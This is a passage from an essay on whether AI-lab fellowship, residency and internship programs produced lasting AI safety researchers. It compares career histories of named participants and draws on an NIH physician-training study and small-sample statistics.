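Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI, working on human feedback and GPT-3, and two at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does alignment research. He then led research on AI agents at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, according to METR's page *Daniel Ziegler*. He was therefore still doing safety work in May 2023, five years after he started. He has since left METR. His current employer is unconfirmed, but he may well work at Anthropic, because dblp's page *Daniel M. Ziegler* lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Jan Leike, Chris Olah and other Anthropic researchers.

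Olsson's path was less direct. By April 2019 she had joined the AI-risk program at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization (Levine, 2019, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*). She was still there when her old school profiled her (Collins, 2020, *Catherine Olsson ’08*). By March 2022 she was at Anthropic and the first author of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the inner workings of language models. LLMpeople, an unofficial directory, still listed her at Anthropic in March 2026. Her five-year mark fell in 2021, between the profile and the paper, so she counts only as a probable lasting safety researcher.

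Her 25 co-authors on the Anthropic paper included Sam McCandlish, a former OpenAI Fellow, and Kamal Ndousse, a former Scholar. She had reached the same lab without going through any program.

This shows that nobody strictly needed a program, but Ziegler and Olsson are a poor guide to how people who tried without one usually fared. 80,000 Hours interviewed them because they had succeeded, and Wiblin himself warned against looking only at the most successful people. Ziegler knew of a couple of good software engineers who had tried out for OpenAI's safety team and given up because they found machine learning too painful. Olsson attributed much of her success to luck, since OpenAI happened to be hiring people like her the year she left her doctorate.

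Both had also studied at MIT and done research before they applied. They resemble the Fellows more than the Scholars. Ziegler's six weeks suggest that someone like McCandlish, with a doctorate in physics, could have managed without a fellowship, but they provide very little evidence about Power.

### Applicants on either side of the line

A better comparison would be with applicants who just missed getting into the same program. Suppose a lab scores every applicant and admits the top eight. The best applicant and the 500th probably differ in many ways, but the eighth and ninth may differ by one interview answer. If, over many classes, people just above the cutoff have much better careers than people just below it, the program probably made the difference. If the two groups do equally well, the program mostly selected people who would have done as well without it.

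Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It requires the scores and later careers of rejected applicants, and Google, OpenAI and DeepMind have published neither. It also measures the effect only on borderline applicants, who may gain more from a program than the strongest applicants, because the strongest have other good options. A lottery among the finalists would avoid this problem, but a lab that has eight places and hopes to hire the people who fill them has little reason to hold one.

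### Physicians who trained at the NIH

Medicine has something close to this comparison. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed physicians who had applied to a training program at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The program brought young doctors to the NIH campus in Maryland for two or three years of research under experienced scientists. It was very selective, accepting 53 of 1,464 applicants in 1963, the one year with reliable figures.

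During the Vietnam War, the program counted as military service, so many doctors with no particular interest in research applied to avoid the draft. This helps the comparison because it weakens the link between wanting to do research and applying.

The NIH screened applicants on paper and then interviewed those who remained. Historians had thought the records of those who failed the interview were lost, until an archivist found their index cards in 2015. Azoulay and colleagues could then trace 3,075 men interviewed between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended the program and 1,146 did not.

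The two groups were not quite alike to begin with. Attendees had published an average of 1.0 papers before they applied, compared with 0.6 for the others, and were more likely to belong to a medical honor society. Azoulay and colleagues corrected for such differences by weighting. They used each man's record to estimate *p*, his probability of attending, and gave him the weight

*w* = 1/*p* if he attended, or 1/(1 − *p*) if he did not

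The weighting gives more influence to the non-attendees who most resembled attendees. Among men who stayed out, one with an excellent record and an 80% chance of attending has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, while one with a weak record and a 20% chance has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The table shows the results before and after adjustment.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
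|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | 23 points | 17 points |
| Last job was in research | 52% | 30% | 22 points | 19 points |
| Papers published after training | 78 | 37 | 109% more | About 65% more |
| Won a major research honor | 7.7% | 2.2% | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |

Selection explains some of each difference, and more than half of the difference in major honors, but a large effect on research careers remains. The adjusted estimate for the attendees alone was slightly lower, at 15 percentage points. By that estimate, of every 69 attendees who went into research, about 54 would have done so anyway and the other 15 did so because of the program. A training program can therefore both select and make researchers, with selection accounting for most of the successes and training for a substantial minority.

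The program also influenced what the physicians studied. Basic science made up about 20% of attendees' published work and 11% of non-attendees'. After adjustment, basic science was still the type of research that increased most. This may be the most relevant result for AI safety, because a program can get someone into research without getting them into safety research. At the NIH, the people around a newcomer seem to have had a lasting effect on what the newcomer studied.

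### How far the NIH result can be trusted

All of this assumes that, among men with similar records, more or less chance decided who got in. That would be wrong if the interviewers noticed promise that was not on the index cards, but Azoulay and colleagues doubted that they could. They cited Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize. He thought he got his place because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. They also cited a Texas medical school that had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews. Those students did as well as their classmates.

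They had hoped for stronger evidence from the draft lottery, which assigned men numbers at random, but a man's number did not predict whether he attended. Physicians who stayed for a third year did better than those who stayed for two, as one would expect if the training worked. But the NIH had by then observed them for two years, so it may have kept the better ones.

There are also reasons to expect smaller effects from the AI programs. The physicians' program lasted two years, compared with three to six months for a Scholar. The draft had concentrated an unusual number of talented people in one place, and Azoulay and colleagues were cautious about whether anyone could recreate that. A physician who missed out could easily spend a career treating patients, whereas a programmer who missed out on a residency could study online and apply for another one. It seems fair to conclude that a short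 apprenticeship can change careers, and that the 12-month residency was more likely to do so than a summer of self-study with an hour of mentoring a week.

### Placement, job offers and prior interest

If programs do change careers, some should do more than others to produce safety researchers. The difference might depend on whether a newcomer worked with a safety team, whether a job followed, and whether the newcomer already cared about safety. The table compares five participants with Ziegler and Olsson.

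| Person | Interest in safety beforehand | Worked with a safety team at the start | Job at the lab afterwards | Later safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave, intern | Strong | Yes | None known | Lasting |
| David Krueger, intern | Unknown | Yes | None known | Lasting |
| Pamela Mishkin, Scholar | Some | No | Yes | For a time |
| Justin Gilmer, resident | No sign of any | No | Yes | For a time |
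| Alethea Power, Scholar | No sign of any | No | Yes | None known |
| Daniel Ziegler, hired directly | Strong | Yes | Already hired | Lasting |
| Catherine Olsson, hired directly | Slight | No | Already hired | Probably lasting |

The team a person first joined best fits the record of who stayed in safety work. Everyone in the table who started on a safety team stayed, and Olsson is the only other person who probably did. A newcomer on a safety team also learns its methods, gets to know the people who hire for such work, and leaves with a relevant paper, which would help explain the pattern. But the evidence is partly circular, because an intern who joined the same team as Gleave and Krueger, disliked the work and published nothing would be missing from the table.

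Job offers are a poor explanation of who stayed in safety research. OpenAI hired all six Fellows from its fall 2018 class, and none of them is confirmed to have stayed in the field. Gleave and Krueger went back to universities and continued to work on safety. An offer mostly kept people at the lab, but not necessarily in safety research. Power and McLeavey both stayed at the lab and worked on other subjects.

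Still, people can move into safety after some time at a lab. When Eloundou spoke at the Girl Geek X event in 2022, OpenAI's Elena Chatziathanasiadou introduced her as someone who had built safety evaluations, or tests for harmful behavior in models. That is enough to count Eloundou as having done safety work for a time, as well as other AI research.

Prior interest is the hardest factor to separate from placement, because people who care about safety apply to safety teams. Ziegler compared several organizations and chose OpenAI's safety team because he thought its approach was the most promising. His career would look the same whether he stayed in the field because of his convictions or because of his colleagues. Olsson and Gilmer are evidence that prior commitment is not essential, since both came to safety-related research through the people they worked with.

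Danielle Ensign's case could help settle the question, because Ensign had a strong safety motive but worked on a self-chosen topic as a Scholar, without a place on a safety team. If Ensign stayed in the field, that would be evidence that motive mattered, but Ensign's later work has not been traced. Later programs such as Anthropic's fellowship will not settle the question either, because the same applicants choose a safety program, work with safety researchers, and often get a job.

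Placement probably has some effect of its own, given what happened to the physicians' choice of subject at the NIH. To measure that effect, a lab would have to take newcomers with no strong preference and randomly assign some of them to its safety team.

### What small classes can show

Even complete records might not be enough to rank the routes. Suppose they showed that three of the 12 known Fellows and four of the 32 Scholars became long-term safety researchers. The fellowship would look twice as good, with a rate of 25% compared with 12.5%.

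Now suppose that the choice of program made no difference, and that the seven successes were scattered at random among the 44 places. The probability that exactly *k* of them would be Fellows is

P(*k*) = C(12, *k*) × C(32, 7 − *k*) / C(44, 7)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding up the results for three or more gives about 28%. Luck alone would thus make the fellowship look at least this good more than a quarter of the time. (The calculation treats McLeavey, who was in both programs, as two people.) If just one of the three Fellows had gone into product work instead, the fellowship's rate would fall to 17% and most of its lead would disappear.

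The interns' record is even less informative. Two out of three is 67%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 9% to 99%, and that doesn't account for how the three were found.

A researcher would need about 150 people from each program to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 25% and 12.5%. Google's residency is the only early program known to have been that large, and the later careers of only three of its residents have been traced.
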